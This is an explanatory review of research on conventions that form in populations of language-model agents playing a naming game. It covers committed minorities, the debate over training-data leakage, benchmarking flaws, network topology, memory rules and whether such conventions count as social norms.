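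The agent is thus biased, even though its first choice doesn't show it. Anyone could detect the bias by showing a single copy of the model invented records of past games, but finding out which records actually occur, and how often, still requires a group. After one game, for example, Llama 3.1 is very slightly more likely to choose Q, the letter that eventually loses.

Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to be the cause. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the version of Llama 3.1 without this training, using two random strings of characters. The model chose one of them 51% of the time at first and 63% after one game.

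### Committed minorities

The experimenters tested how firmly a group holds to its letter by giving every agent a record containing only that letter and then introducing committed agents, which always chose the other one. The last two columns of the table give the smallest share of committed agents that made the rest switch. This share is about 10% in the minimal naming game and was about 25% in Centola's experiments with people.

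The share of committed agents needed to change a language model group's letter ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. A single committed agent among 48 was enough to switch a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because those groups were twice as large and had a memory of three games, and each test was run only three times. For the other models, the experimenters counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds, so they would have missed slower ones.

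### Whether the models already knew the game

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the agents might simply be reproducing their training data. That data probably includes the literature on coordination games, so a model that recognises the game could predict how it usually ends.

Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times what the set-up resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave all three answers but did not mention the naming game by name. Barrie and Törnberg argued that disguising the letters would not help because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. They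 proposed inventing an entirely new game.

They also objected that the program itself reduces an agent's options to the last successful letter, which would make agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defended this rule as a standard part of the naming game. Later simulations answer the objection better, because nearly all groups still agree when the program only adds the latest game to an agent's record and removes the oldest.

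The reply answers the main objection by pointing out that the models had misread the situation. When the team asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. GPT-4.1 had advised players to lock in their first successful choice, but in a group different pairs succeed with different letters, so agents that followed this advice would stay divided. Agents reciting a known outcome also would not switch from an established letter to a committed minority's, or drop it spontaneously as Llama 3.1 did.

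The measured probabilities strengthen this argument. After one game, an agent almost always copies its partner's last letter. If agents did only that, no group would ever agree, because when a Q user meets an M user, the two swap letters and the totals stay the same. Agreement has to come from how agents weigh the older games in their records, which the advice Barrie and Törnberg collected does not cover.

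The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. A group's agreement is just as much a product of its games if its members already knew from training that repeating a success is rewarded. Steels's agents had a rule for repeating successes built in. The reply is convincing on this point, but it does not establish that the models worked out their strategy from the payoffs. They may match because matching is rewarded, or because players do so in texts about such games.

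An experiment can separate these two explanations by rewarding players for choosing *different* letters. Agents that follow the payoffs should then stop matching, while agents that follow a familiar script should keep matching. To find out where the strategy came from, researchers would also need a model trained without texts about coordination games.

### Shuffled names and the minimal game's 2,076 interactions

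Bin Tareaf ran the reversed game in August 2026 as part of SILICA, a set of tests that compares groups of language models with published results on people (*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, 2026). The study used 12 openly available models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. The naming game again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five games. A convention counted as formed when at least 95% of the last 50 games were matches.

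According to Bin Tareaf, rewarding mismatches did not reverse the formation of conventions, which counts in SILICA as a sign of robustness. It could equally be a sign of the opposite, because if agents kept matching when it lost them points, they were not following the payoffs, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected. However, a model's ability to identify an experiment from its instructions did not predict its behavior in any of the games.

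A different control changed the study's own conclusion. With the ordinary payoffs, ten of the 12 models formed conventions, and six did so after 50 games, the earliest point at which the rule could detect one. In the five of these whose games Bin Tareaf could inspect, each of the first 20 games was already a match on the first name in the list. The agents seemed to agree without any negotiation. But they had all seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the results were as follows:

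| Models | Games to a convention, same list | Games to a convention, shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the fastest | 50 | 75 to 129 |
| Gemma 2 | 130 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 14 to 24 times as many, and only in two of three runs |

Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so this flaw does not affect their results. With shuffled lists, the five fast models still converged on the same name in every run. They apparently shared a preference for the name itself, which shortened the negotiation but did not replace it.

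Bin Tareaf compares these figures with the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. The language models that converged were between two and 28 times as fast. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline, though. When Flint Ashery and colleagues simulated the minimal game with 24 agents and ten names, its success curve followed those of their language models, most of which agreed within about 360 games. The two versions of the minimal game probably differ in their details.

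Agreement in the SILICA runs was also sensitive to the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model never formed a convention under the standard prompt but always did when the prompt gave the agents a self-interested personality. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's personality in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description in a table.

Committed minorities overturned the convention in seven of the models. The minority had to make up 20% of the group in two of these models and at least 30% in the other five, so Bin Tareaf concludes that none fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. In a group of 24, the difference between 20% and 21% is less than one agent.

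### A lookup table in place of the model

Querying a language model for every move becomes too expensive in large groups. Flint and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the original experiment, avoided this by querying the model about every possible record in advance. With two words, each game has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 records of five games. Adding the shorter records from the start of a run gives 1,365.

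For each record, the model assigns a score to every word or word fragment that could come next. Flint and colleagues keep only the scores of the two allowed words and turn them into probabilities with a softmax, as the Brussels neural agents did, at a temperature of 0.5. If *her* has a score of 2.0 and *his* a score of 1.5, the probability of *her* is 73%. The simulation stores these probabilities in a table. When an agent plays, the simulation looks up its record, draws a word with the stored probabilities and updates the record.

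The lookup table is fixed and the same for all agents, and only an agent's position in it changes. Steels's agents each have their own association table, which changes after every game.

Flint and colleagues checked the method on Microsoft's Phi-4 by comparing the stored probabilities with 1,000 actual answers for each of 64 records. The probabilities and answers differed significantly for four records, about as many as would be expected by chance. Groups simulated with the stored probabilities also chose each word about as often as groups that queried the model.

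### Group size and predictability

Flint and colleagues applied the method to Phi-4, Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They used 11 pairs of words linked to social stereotypes, such as *her* and *his* or *old* and *young*. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred *straight* to *gay*, but groups of six or more tended to settle on *gay*. All four models made nearly the same first choices between *her* and *his*, yet two models' groups settled on *her* and the other two models' groups on *his*.

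The article's title calls this "collective misalignment", which is a strong term. The words in this game do not describe people, so a group that settles on one has not expressed a view about anyone. However, the results show that tests of a single agent's first choice cannot predict what a group will do.

The favoured word won more often in larger groups. In GPT-4o groups choosing between *White* and *African*, *African* won 63%, 72%, 98% and finally 100% of runs as the groups grew. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between *short* and *tall*, and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between *Black* and *White*.

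In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can decide which word the group adopts. In a group of *N* agents, chance shifts a word's share by only about 1/√*N*, or 1% when *N* is 10,000, so in a large enough group even a slight bias in the agents' responses outweighs it. In the minimal naming game, chance decides the outcome at any group size because the rules favour neither word.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with equations. If *xₖ* is the share of agents with record *k*, then

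d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢ* *xⱼ* *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*)

*Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with record *i* has record *k* after playing an agent with record *j*. The first term removes agents whose record has just changed, and the sum adds those who arrive at record *k*. Solving these equations shows two ways a large group can become predictable. For some pairs of words, agreement on the weaker word is unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to end it. For others, agreement on either word would last, but a group that starts without records always moves towards the stronger one.

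The exceptions were the pairs *old*/*young* and *less*/*more*, where large groups of Llama 3.1 agents often failed to agree on one word and kept using both.

### Who talks to whom, and how much they remember

In these experiments any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same lookup tables and placed between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks. They compared a fully mixed group with three kinds of random network: one in which every agent had four neighbours, one in which the number of neighbours varied slightly, and one in which a few hubs had very many.

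For three of the four models, agreement took longest when every agent had four neighbours. QwQ agents with four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as those in a fully mixed group, depending on the words. With 16 neighbours, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama 3.1 did not follow this pattern, and for three pairs of words the order was reversed.

The network changed which word won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, both with GPT-4o. In one, fully mixed groups of 100,000 always settled on *she* rather than *he*, but groups with four neighbours per agent always settled on *he*. A bias measured in a fully mixed group therefore may not hold on a network, even when the agents are identical.

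The position of committed agents mattered much more. On the network with hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. For most of the models, a convention was also easier to overturn on a network than in a fully mixed group.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied memory as well. They queried Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash directly, using 16 agents, each with three neighbours. They tested eight networks with memories of two, five or ten games, and ran each combination 18 times, for 432 runs of 1,600 games.

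A longer memory made groups settle more slowly on four decentralised networks, where any two agents were only a few steps apart. On the other four, which had more central positions or tighter clusters, it made groups settle sooner, but different parts of the network settled on different letters. Agents in closely connected neighbourhoods matched their partners more often than agents that linked separate parts of the network.

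This is consistent with the agreement that Passaro and colleagues found on their networks. Those networks had random links, so they had few tight clusters, and the runs could last up to 100,000 rounds instead of 100. In the minimal naming game, too, tight clusters can keep a different name from the rest of the network.

To describe how agents used their memories, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two rules from game theory. Under *reinforcement learning*, an agent prefers the letter that has earned it the most points per use. Under *fictitious play*, it expects partners to choose each letter as often as they have done recently, and picks the letter with the best expected payoff:

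expected payoff = 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of remembered games in which partners chose that letter. Suppose an agent has chosen M in all of its last five games, while its partners chose M twice and Q three times. Under reinforcement learning, the agent favours M, which has earned it an average of 10 points, over Q, which counts as 0 because the agent has never tried it. Under fictitious play, the agent favours Q, because the expected payoff is 40 points for Q and 10 for M.

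Fictitious play described the agents' choices well. This makes them more like De Vylder's amplifying agents, which remember a limited number of words and favour the most common one, than like the speakers in the scored naming game, which strengthen a word because they have succeeded with it. Fictitious play also fits the earlier measurements of Llama 3.1, because an agent that follows it with only one past game to consider copies the letter its partner chose in that game.

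### When a convention counts as a norm

Some researchers would call a convention among language models a social norm. Definitions of that term differ widely. Work on norms in artificial agents has often counted any behaviour that a set share of the group adopts, from 35% to 100% depending on the study. Some accounts of human norms, by contrast, require a motive to follow and enforce them. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argued for a definition based on behaviour alone, with three tests:

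1. **Regularity.** The members of the group come to behave more alike.
2. **Social maintenance.** The behaviour persists because members affect something that matters to one another, or did so earlier in the same group. If animals in a dry landscape all drink at the only pool, this is not a norm, because the landscape is enough to explain it.
3. **Several possible outcomes.** Groups in similar conditions can settle on different behaviours. High-speed trading firms fail this test. They put pressure on one another, but always towards the same outcome, the greatest possible speed.

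Anagnou and Salge count the shared letter in the original experiment as a norm by these tests, though it passes the last one only weakly because certain letters won so often. In the larger simulations by Flint and colleagues, all groups above the threshold size that reach agreement choose the same word, so the behaviour is no longer a norm. Anagnou and Salge call it *social scaffolding*, their term for a regularity that members maintain but whose outcome is fixed in advance.

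Oddly, this means that a group of 20 can have a norm while a group of 20,000 does not, even if the agents in both follow the same rules and put the same pressure on one another. Researchers also cannot tell from a single group whether it has a norm, because the last test requires many runs. The definition of a convention that Flint Ashery and colleagues use in their reply avoids this problem, because it requires only that everyone expects the same choice when there are two or more equivalent options. The two words earn the same points in a group of any size, so the shared word is a convention even when it was certain to win.

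Anagnou and Salge's other criticism, which does not depend on where they draw this line, is that the agents care about matching, or act as if they do, because the prompt awards points for it. The experiments therefore show that language models can sustain a convention when someone gives them a reason to, but not which conventions they would form on their own. An AI agent that buys supplies for a company, for example, may be told only to "get a good deal", with no score for agreeing with anyone.

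None of these naming-game experiments directly applied the test of social maintenance. Anagnou and Salge infer from the game's setup that the agents pass it. To apply the test, an experimenter could delete the points from the prompt, keep the record of past choices, and see whether the agents still match.
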